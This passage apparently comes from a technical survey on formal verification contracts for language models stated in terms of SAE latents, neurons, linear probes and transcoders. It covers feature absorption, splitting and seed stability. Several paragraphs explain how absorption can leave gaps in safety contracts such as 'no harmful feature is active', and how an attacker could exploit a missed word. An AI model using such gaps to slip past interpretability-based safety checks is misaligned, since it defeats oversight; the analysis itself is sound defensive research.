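These combine into one contract whose precondition is "u₁ ≥ 1 or u₂ ≥ 1 or u₃ ≥ 1". Any activation that satisfies the combined condition satisfies at least one of the three, and the corresponding contract then guarantees R. The upstream module must now guarantee that at least one child fires:

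{P} f {u₁ ≥ 1 or u₂ ≥ 1 or u₃ ≥ 1}

With ReLU latents, a solver can check this in one search for an input on which all three are below 1. But a method that keeps a separate range for each latent, as CoVeNN does for neurons, would fail. Every child is zero on some inputs, so all three ranges start at zero and permit a code in which none of them fires. Bounding the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which equals p if the split is perfect, would help. In a language model, the engineer could also divide P by whether the last token is a comma, a full stop or a question mark, and prove one child's clause in each case.

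Conditions that require something to be absent translate differently. The clause p = 0 becomes u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0 and u₃ = 0, so a separate range for each latent is enough. If the engineer overlooks another relevant latent in the new dictionary, such as one for dashes, the new condition allows text that the old one excluded. Feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does, can create the same kind of gap.

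To keep the old proof about f, the engineer has to show that p ≥ 1 implies the new condition on every activation f can produce. A case with two children shows what this involves:

p = ReLU(a₁),  u₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂),  u₂ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

The children's scores add up to 2a₁, so whenever p is at least 1, at least one child is too. Now suppose the second child's score is a₁ − a₂ + 0.1a₃. The activation (1, −0.1, −2) gives p = 1, but both children are only 0.9, so the implication is false. If the contract also guarantees that a₃ stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the scores add up to at least 1.95 whenever p is at least 1, and the old proof still works with the children's threshold lowered to 0.975.

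Without bounds on the activation, the implication generally requires the parent's encoder direction to be a sum of non-negative multiples of the children's directions. Three separately trained directions in a 2,048-dimensional space will almost never meet this condition exactly. A usable translation therefore needs a range for the activation, which the first module's proof must already provide to bound the residual. With ranges for the coordinates, the check for ReLU latents is a small linear program with no binary variables and takes far less computation than proving the module's contract again.

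### When training would return the same dictionary

Engineers wouldn't need translations between seeds if training always led to nearly the same SAE. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs agree closely, apart from the order and signs of their latents, if both meet six assumptions:

- *Near-orthogonality*: for the latents active on either of any two inputs, ‖Dz‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖².
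- *Rich combinations*: every latent is the only one shared by some pair of active sets, and any two latents also occur in separate active sets with nothing in common.
- *Small error*: the residual is at most ε long on every input, with ε below a stated limit.
- *Diversity*: the codes that share an active set fill a region with positive volume instead of lying on a thin slice.
- *Bounded activations*: no activation is longer than B.
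- *Best fit*: the active latents have the values that minimise the error.

Write k for the number of active latents and ζ for a measure of how varied the codes are. After the latents have been paired and their signs adjusted, matching directions differ by at most 2ρ, where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),  α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and the codes of the same activation differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ (B + ε)/(1 − δ)

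Both limits shrink to zero as ε does. The proof treats each active set as a flat patch that approximates part of the data. If the errors are small, each patch of one SAE must lie close to a patch of the other. Two patches that share a single latent meet along that latent's direction, so the latents can be matched one by one.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalized the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This exposed a flaw in the original diversity assumption. It provided k inputs with varied codes and the same active set in the first SAE, but the proof also needed those inputs to share an active set in the second. With k = 2, for example, inputs with codes (2, 1) and (1, 2) are enough to determine a patch of the first SAE. But if the second SAE encodes those inputs with different active sets,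 neither of its two patches has to lie near the first SAE's patch.

The version of the assumption listed above repairs the proof. The second SAE has finitely many active sets, so at least one of them covers a positive-volume part of the region, and that part contains k varied codes. Lean checks the matching argument and the explicit bounds, while the step from the new assumption to the varied codes is proved on paper. Formalizing the proof also showed that these bounds don't need the best-fit assumption or the second half of the rich-combinations assumption.

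Current SAEs have errors far above the theorem's limit. Even if the directions were perfectly orthogonal (δ = 0), the theorem would require ε to be at most ζ/(24√k). With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, ζ can't be much more than 1, so no residual could be longer than about 0.007. The TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.41. The repaired assumption makes the limit even stricter. A dictionary of 4,096 latents with 40 active has about 10⁹⁶ possible active sets, so the part of the region that can be used in the proof may be tiny, and ζ shrinks with it.

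When Nelson and colleagues retrained the TopK SAE with new seeds, matching directions had an average cosine of 0.81. The latents active in both SAEs made up 40 percent of those active in either. Allowing latents to be negative raised this overlap to 63 percent, but adding a penalty that pushes directions towards orthogonality lowered it to 53 percent. A more powerful encoder gave the smallest error but an overlap of only 38 percent, although it had reached 99.7 percent on artificial data. The plain TopK SAE's 40 percent overlap means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token have an active partner after retraining. An engineer who switched to the new SAE would have to translate clauses about the other 17 another way.

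## Feature absorption and the gaps it leaves in a condition

A latent can miss part of the concept in its label even if its definition never changes. One cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays at zero on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Splitting visibly removes the general latent from the dictionary, but absorption leaves it there looking normal, so an engineer could use it in a contract without noticing the cases it misses.

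### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every token. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a latent for "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". The model can still name the first letter of "short", so the activation must contain that information. Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short".

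To find out which latents carried a word's first letter, the researchers asked the model for that letter and set one latent at a time to zero. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The researchers had also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to recognise words that start with S. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

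The S component of latent 1085 is easy to overlook because the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

### How absorption lowers the training loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with an SAE with four latents and four artificial features, which had perpendicular directions of length 1. Feature 0 was present in 25 percent of samples and each of the others in 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". In this case, the latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became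 the sum of both features' directions.

Their proof shows why. Let f₀ and f₁ be the two features' directions, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The encoder and decoder are

z₀ = ReLU((f₀ − δf₁) · a),  d₀ = f₀

z₁ = ReLU(f₁ · a),  d₁ = f₁ + δf₀

If only feature 0 is present, the activation is f₀. Then z₀ = 1 and z₁ = 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the activation is f₀ + f₁. Then z₀ = 1 − δ and z₁ = 1, which gives

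(1 − δ)f₀ + (f₁ + δf₀) = f₀ + f₁

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the latents add up to 2 − δ. More absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy. With the frequencies above, the average sum of the latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The reconstruction would be wrong if feature 1 occurred alone, but that never happens.

This proof does not account for the length of d₁, which grows from 1 to √2. If the penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its direction, as in Templeton and colleagues' loss, the penalty for a sample with both features is λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)). It still falls to about 1.4λ, the same reduction as for Leask and colleagues' blue square. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for directions of fixed length and extend it to TopK. With TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can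 reduce the error elsewhere.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of feature 0, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on samples where both features had strength 1, and did not fire when feature 0 weakened to 0.75. In another test, feature 0 was absent from 5 percent of the samples containing feature 1, and the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.67 when both were present. A clause such as z₀ ≥ 1 can therefore fail even when that latent fires.

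### Why more training doesn't close the gap

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that a dictionary with a separate latent for each level of a hierarchy is not even a local optimum. The proof covers plain dictionary learning, where every activation gets the best possible code under a sparsity penalty.

Suppose the directions of a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent are separated by an angle θ, and the values of "labrador" are shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and minimum −1. At a local optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range of these values on samples where "dog" is off. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, its value on those samples is always −1, so the two latents must have the same direction. At any other angle, some small change to the code lowers the loss.

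Absorption turns the general latent into "dog, but not a labrador". The "labrador" latent is then sometimes active while the general latent is off, so the range extends from −1 to a positive number and the condition can hold. Longer training or better optimisation is therefore unlikely to bring back the original "dog" latent.

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On text like its training data, none of 14 million latent pairs violated it. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most were hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So engineers can't assume that a relation between two latents on training text will hold on other text. The condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, and Dorrell did not derive it for TopK or JumpReLU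 encoders.

### How often absorption occurs

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the latent, or the few split latents, that best identify each letter. They then look at tokens where all of these latents are inactive but the probe identifies the letter correctly. A token counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction partly aligns with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter.

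They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Jin and colleagues report a rate of 19 percent for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. That SAE has 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active.

The original metric probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores latents that fire too weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the token where the model answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extended the metric to cover all of these cases. Small differences in such scores should carry little weight, however, because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*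 that SAEBench's metrics vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

These rates are all for first letters. A safety contract would cover concepts such as weapons or deception, which have no list of right answers.

### Four places for a latent in a contract

The effect of a gap depends on where the latent appears in the contract. Let C be "the word starts with S" and L be "latent 6510 fires". Suppose for simplicity that the latent never fires on other words, so L implies C. Because of the gap, C doesn't imply L. Let f be the layers up to the SAE, g the layers after it, and R "the model answers S when asked for the first letter".

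With L as the precondition, the contract {L} g {R} may be true and provable, but it doesn't cover "short". If the previous module can guarantee only C, the two contracts can't be composed, because C doesn't imply L.

**Negated precondition.** An engineer may want to prove that the model never answers S for words that start with another letter, written {not C} g {not R}. Replacing C with the latent L gives {not L} g {not R}, which also covers "short". The model does answer S for "short", so the new contract is false even if the intended one is true. In other cases the stronger contract might be true but harder to prove.

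The contract {C} f {L}, which has L as its postcondition, is false because "short" is a counterexample. The engineer could exclude the words that the latent misses and prove the contract for the rest. That proof would be sound because L implies C.

**Negated postcondition.** Here a proof can succeed and still mislead its reader. The following contract is true:

{the word is "short"} f {latent 6510 is silent}

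Anyone who takes the latent's silence to mean that the concept is absent would conclude that "short" doesn't start with S.

Absorption doesn't make the composition rule invalid. If the next contract is {not L} g {Q}, its proof already covers every activation on which the latent is inactive, including the one for "short". Absorption becomes a problem when "not L" is the last line of the proof and a person reads it as a statement about the concept.

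"No harmful feature is active" is a statement of this kind. Suppose a latent labelled "instructions for making explosives" does not activate for one particular explosive, which has its own latent. The model could then explain how to make that explosive even if a correct proof showed that the general latent stays inactive on all permitted prompts. Later proofs would not reveal the problem, because the original proof contains no error.

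In practice, latents also fire on some cases outside the concept. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with few active latents tend to be precise but miss many words, while those in SAEs with many active latents miss fewer words but give more false positives. The denser SAE suits a clause about absence better. Its false positives make the clause harder to prove, but an inactive latent is stronger evidence that the concept is absent. The sparser SAE is safer for a clause about presence, so an engineer may want a different SAE for each kind of clause.

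### Which relation a contract needs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a concept as a set C of activations and compares it with the set θ on which a latent, or a combination of latents, is active. It defines three levels of agreement:

- *Detection*: θ covers C, but may include other activations too.
- *Separation*: θ covers C and excludes the other observed data.
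- *Approximation*: θ also excludes activations outside C that nobody has observed.

The paper splits the total error into missing error (the share of data in C but not in θ) and contamination error (the share in θ but not in C). Absorption is missing error on a narrower concept inside C.

We can infer that a concept is absent when its latent doesn't fire only if θ covers C, which the paper calls detection. Contamination doesn't invalidate this inference. Inferring that the concept is present when the latent fires requires θ to lie inside C. However, the paper defines detection by probability on observed data, so activations that never occurred in that data don't affect it. A worst-case guarantee requires θ to cover C on every activation that the previous module can produce.

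Total error is a poor measure of a latent when the concept is rare. In one of the paper's experiments with artificial data, the combination of latents chosen by total error missed the target concept almost entirely. Its total error was only 12.5 percent because the target made up about an eighth of the data. If a harmful concept occurred in 0.1 percent of the data, a latent that never fired would have a total error of 0.1 percent. For clauses about absence, the relevant number is the missing error divided by the frequency of the concept.

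The paper combines latents by requiring all of them to be active. This can reduce contamination, but it can't repair absorption, because each added latent can only shrink the region. In another experiment, adding a fifth latent to a good combination of four cut its F1 score, which counts both false positives and false negatives, from 0.85 to 0.09. Closing a gap requires joining latents with "or", so that an input meets the condition if any one of them is active.

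### Adding the absorbing latents to the clause

The engineer can replace "latent 6510 fires" with "latent 6510 or latent 1085 fires", and add every other latent that has absorbed part of the S direction. As with split latents, the clause about absence then requires that none of them fire, which is easier for a verifier to handle than the "or" in a clause about presence.

Geometry also limits what such a list can do. *A Geometric View* proves when ReLU latents joined by "and" can separate a concept. Swapping the concept with its absence gives the condition for "or", which is that no activation with the concept may lie in the smallest convex region containing all the activations without it (their convex hull). Even when this condition holds, a trained dictionary may not contain the right latents.

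The main difficulty is completing the list of latents. For the letter S, the engineer can run every token in the vocabulary through the model, although context might still change which latents fire. For explosives, no complete set of examples exists, and one missing latent leaves a gap in the condition.

Absorbing latents also represent other things. Latent 1085 mostly represents the word "short", which does no harm here because every variant starts with S. But a latent for chlorine might absorb part of "dangerous chemicals" and also fire on text about swimming pools, so a contract that required it to be zero would reject harmless text. A contract that listed enough absorbing latents would come close to requiring all rare latents to be zero, a condition most ordinary text fails.

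### Training dictionaries with smaller gaps

Several new kinds of SAE reduce absorption during training. Jin and colleagues trained four kinds, with five random seeds each, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The KL score in the table measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, from 0 (as bad as setting the activation to zero) to 1 (predictions unchanged).

| SAE | Absorption rate | KL score |
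|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.9597 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the lowest absorption rate. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, as must each larger part, up to the whole dictionary. Suppose the first part in the two-feature example contains only the latent for feature 0. On a sample with both features, the first part's squared error is 1 if that latent fires and 2 if it has been fully absorbed. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.6λ, so with a small λ it raises the total loss. This protects the general latent only if it belongs to an earlier part than the specific one. Two latents in the same part can still absorb each other's cases.

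Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately, and Karvonen and colleagues also found them slightly worse on the usual measures. They score about 0.2 points out of 100 lower than BatchTopK on the KL score. For a contract about absence, cutting absorption to a fifth matters more than that loss. But low absorption doesn't establish that the latents match the network's features, and Matryoshka SAEs matched them poorly in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

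OrtSAE penalizes dictionary directions that are too similar. Jin and colleagues' own method, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar and adds this penalty:

cos² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over a batch of samples. Because of the square root, a few more activations add little to the norm of a latent that is already active on many samples, and more to the norm of one that is active on few. Take 100 samples from the two-feature example, 20 with feature 0 alone and 5 with both. The norms add up to √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 without absorption and √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6 with full absorption. The ordinary sparsity penalty is instead lower with full absorption, at 27 compared with 30 without it.

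The sum of the norms is not lowest at zero absorption, however. If A and B are the summed squares of the general feature where it occurs alone and of the specific feature, the minimum is at an absorption of

1 / (1 + √(A/B))

In the 100 samples, A/B is 4 and the minimum is at one third. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio of about 82 in their SAEs, which puts the minimum at about 0.1, where the general latent still fires at 90 percent of its proper strength. The cos² factor helps reduce absorption further by pushing the two directions apart. Absorption was above the minimum in 88 percent of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they examined, so the norms pushed it down. They call this a theoretical guarantee, but it describes the direction in which training pushes absorption, and any particular activation could still have a gap. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE in the table is also smaller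 than the variation between seeds.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Each latent below the top level has a parent, and the encoder sets the latent to zero unless its parent is active. This guarantees, without a solver, that whenever a child is active, its parent is too. A single clause stating that a parent is inactive therefore ensures that all its descendants are inactive.

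Even so, the rule relates latents only to other latents. If the parent "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", the encoder also silences any "short" latent below it. The information may then end up in another branch of the tree or in the residual. A perfect relation between two latents also need not reflect a relation between concepts. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" that fired only when a latent for times such as "today" was also weakly active. They added a training loss to discourage such pairs, but some remain.

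On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. They also had more dead latents, which never fire. The parent rule adds another discontinuity for a verifier to handle, because a child's value can drop straight to zero when its parent switches off.

A worst-case guarantee would require zero absorption, which none of these methods achieves. A statistical guarantee can allow for a small rate. If a harmful concept occurs in 1 percent of prompts and its latent misses 3.6 percent of those, the latent fails to activate on about 4 harmful prompts in every 10,000 prompts. But the misses are not random. Latent 6510 misses a particular word, and an attacker who knew of a similar gap in a safety contract could use the missed word in every prompt.

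## Neurons, trained probes and transcoder features as alternatives

Absorption, splitting and the residual all arise because an SAE only approximates the activation it describes. An engineer could instead write contracts in terms of the network's own neurons, whose activations can be read exactly, or in terms of probes, which are directions trained to detect one named concept. A third option is to use the features of a transcoder, which learns a dictionary as an SAE does but predicts a module's output from its input.

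### What neurons reconstruct exactly

In a transformer, the neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies their activations h by a fixed matrix, apart from any constant offset, to get its output:

m = W h

The neurons therefore determine m with no residual. They also add nothing to the solver's problem, because any proof about the layer has to include them anyway. Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, each of which computes two numbers from the layer's input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other. These are harder for a solver than ReLUs, but a contract written in SAE latents would have to handle them too.

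This exactness doesn't extend to the residual stream, where a cut between blocks has to go. The stream after L layers is a longer sum:

r = embedding + attention outputs + W₁h₁ + … + W_L h_L

A contract could bound the neurons of every earlier layer, but it would still need other variables for the embedding and the attention outputs. The residual stream's coordinates are a poor choice for these. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. No such nonlinearity acts on the output's coordinates.

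Arora and colleagues found that, with a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results when all the others were held at their average values. SAE latents did no better, even though their circuits could include error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier comparison heavily favoured latents, with about 100 explaining most of the same behaviour in Pythia-70M while 1,500 neurons explained only half. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work used MLP outputs rather than activations as its neuron baseline. Their own test covered simple sentence templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each of four tasks, so it supports short neuron lists only for narrow properties.

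### Whether people can read neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A contract clause that keeps this neuron below a high threshold excludes text about the Titanic, but a clause that requires it to be silent also excludes much harmless text about ships.

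The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons more directly. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, a second model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also affect the model most. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so even a sample that large can't establish a worst-case limit on activation.

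*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron's output vector and tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because it fires on such different topics, this neuron would be a confusing variable for the topic of a text, but it would be a clear one for what the layer writes.

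They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so people can interpret them, but one inactive neuron is weak evidence that the fact is absent. A contract clause about the fact's absence would have to list all of them, which is the same difficulty that absorption creates for latents.

Some evidence suggests that networks can mix unrelated concepts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 specialised ones. Each ordinary neuron drew 80 percent of its influence from about 150 specialised neurons. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The imitating layer learned only to copy outputs, never to predict text, so it may mix concepts more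 than a layer trained in the usual way. Cammarata, by contrast, found that image models with less capacity learn coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of combining unrelated ones.

The specialised neurons came from a small language model designed to have readable ones, with only eight neurons active in each MLP layer on any token. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could tell active from inactive examples 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. An engineer who can choose the architecture could therefore have a short list of active variables and no residual at the MLP's output. This has been shown only for a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and the top-k rule makes the problem harder for the solver, as it does in an SAE.

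### How many neurons a condition needs

A neuron contract loses its exactness if it mentions only some of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. ("Experts" are alternative MLPs, of which the model uses a few for each token.) The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent:

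| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer across its 62 layers, whereas a public SAE typically has 50 or 100 active latents. This comparison is biased in the SAE's favor, because its latents leave much more of the activation unexplained. Even so, a contract with 4,600 clauses per layer would be too long for anyone to read, and the selected neurons also change from token to token.

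The weak neurons don't need individual descriptions, though. Suppose the contract names the strong neurons in a layer and limits each of the other 10,000 to ±0.01. Their activation vector then has length at most 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so together they can change the layer's output by at most ‖W′‖, the spectral norm of their output weights. If their weight vectors were random, with length 1 in 2,048 dimensions, ‖W′‖ would be about 3.2. Their contribution is again an error term, but a verifier can bound it from the neuron ranges it already computes, without propagating anything through an encoder.

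Neurons also have no dictionary size or random seed for the engineer to choose, but they can still change when the model is retrained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a case study in which fine-tuning reused neuron functions from pretraining, so some contracts might need only new thresholds, not new variables, after fine-tuning. New thresholds are less likely to be enough after training from scratch.

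### Trained probes

A linear probe is a direction p and a threshold t, fitted to activations that people have labelled. It reports the concept as present when

p · a ≥ t

A threshold on a linear probe is one linear inequality, so it adds almost no work for a solver, and the probe can read the residual stream directly. With the usual penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, so training on the same labelled activations with the same settings gives the same probe. Two SAEs trained on the same data, however, can differ in most of their latents.

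Probes also avoid the mechanism behind absorption. In the two-feature example, with complete absorption, the general latent's score before its ReLU is (f₀ − f₁) · a. This score is 0 whether an activation has both features or neither, so no threshold can tell the two cases apart. The probe f₀ · a scores 1 when both features are present and 0 when neither is. If a probe misses some labelled cases, the engineer can lower its threshold until it catches them all. This produces more false alarms, which a clause about absence can tolerate.

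The published comparisons mostly favour training on labels. Arora and colleagues, citing two studies from 2025, note that sparse dictionaries "are often outperformed by supervised methods". In a 2026 comparison by Shone and Dunlap, neurons selected without labels detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like the scores for SAEs, these results are averages over test data and give no worst-case guarantee.

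The main weakness of probes is that they need labels. Someone has to think of a concept and collect examples before training a probe for it, so a contract made of probes can't cover a danger that nobody thought of. An SAE at least produces candidate features that its makers didn't anticipate.

A clause on a probe's output may also be insufficient to guarantee what the next module does. In the running example, the next module computes a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃, and its output must be positive. A probe that reads a₁ leaves the other two coordinates free, so even a very high threshold doesn't guarantee a positive output. A clause on the direction (1, −1, 2) would be enough by itself, but no label would lead an engineer to that direction. Labels pick out directions that people have words for, and the next module may depend on other directions.

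### Transcoders

Transcoders learn what a module does. For an MLP with input x, a top-k transcoder computes

ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and training brings ŷ close to the MLP's true output. An SAE on the same output would start from the output itself. The transcoder's latents therefore link a condition on the module's input to what the module writes, which is the step a contract has to prove.

Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE and a transcoder on a small model whose specialised neurons are the true components of each layer's output, so the correct answer was known. They gave both methods the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. On average, the closest transcoder direction to each true output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder's error was 1 percent of the variance and the SAE's was 3.8 percent. The SAE could have represented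 the layer perfectly, but its training found other directions that reconstructed well. The transcoder's similarity of 0.71 is also far from full recovery of the neurons.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the methods on ordinary models and introduced a skip transcoder, which adds a linear term W_skip x to the output. In the table, the description score is how accurately a language model judges, from a latent's description, whether highlighted words activate the latent. The loss increase is how much worse the studied model's predictions become when the approximation replaces the MLP's output.

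| Model and method | Description score | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M, transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M, skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 80.5% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoder | 84.6% | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder was easier to describe than the SAE but slightly worse for the model's predictions. Adding the linear term removed the disadvantage in predictions, and solvers handle linear terms easily. But the term depends on the whole input, so the latents alone no longer determine the approximate output, and a contract would need further clauses for the term. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders in an image generator were comparable to or modestly better than SAEs at the same sparsity.

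A transcoder also leaves an error, y − ŷ, and a worst-case limit on it is probably harder to prove than one on an SAE's residual at the same place. The proof has to compare the transcoder with the MLP on every allowed input, so it must include the units of both, which for Pythia-160M means 3,072 neurons plus at least 32,768 latents. Later proofs could use the transcoder alone, but it has about ten times as many units as the layer it replaces. Combined errors across layers can also change a model's predictions. Barez and colleagues report that when a transcoder's reconstructions replace all of a model's MLP layers, its top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts.

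A transcoder can closely match a module's output and still respond differently to changes in the input. A staircase with steps of 0.1 approximates the line y = x to within 0.05, but its slope is zero between steps. A Lipschitz constant calculated for the transcoder may therefore be wrong for the module, and the error recursion needs the module's constant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the derivatives agree for six public transcoders on Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in cosine similarity than the layer's own neurons. The transcoder latents that correspond to single neurons accounted for almost all the agreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a training penalty on differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the module's. Like other training penalties,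 it would reduce the average difference without guaranteeing a maximum.

### The four candidates compared

| Variables | Computable | Sufficient | Tractable | Stable | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | Yes | Usually only with a clause on the residual | Simple clauses are; the residual clause adds the whole encoder | While the SAE is frozen | Often, with gaps from absorption |
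| Neurons | Yes | For an MLP's output, if all are bounded; not for the residual stream | Yes, no added units | While the model is unchanged, and partly after fine-tuning | Disputed; best for strong activations |
| Trained probes | Yes | Rarely on their own | Yes, one linear inequality each | Name and labels survive retraining; the direction needs refitting | Yes, for labelled concepts |
| Transcoder latents | Yes, from the module's input | Only with a limit on the error | Harder, since the proof must include the MLP too | While the transcoder is frozen | Often, and more than SAE latents in most tests |

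Neurons and probes have nearly opposite strengths, so an engineer could combine them. A probe clause would state the part of the condition that people need to understand, and the proof would use interval bounds on the next layer's neurons. No published proof appears to do this for a language model.

Let a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a neuron in the next module compute ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 0.6). From the ranges alone, its input can be as high as 1.4. Now suppose the first module also guarantees that a probe for some concept stays low:

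a₁ + 0.5a₂ ≤ 0

The largest possible value of a₁ + a₂ is then 0.5, at a₁ = −0.5 and a₂ = 1. The neuron's input is at most −0.1, so the neuron must be off. With the readable clause, the proof no longer has to cover the case where the neuron is on. For a real layer, the same calculation is a small linear program for each neuron, although layer normalization between the stream and the neurons would make it less exact.

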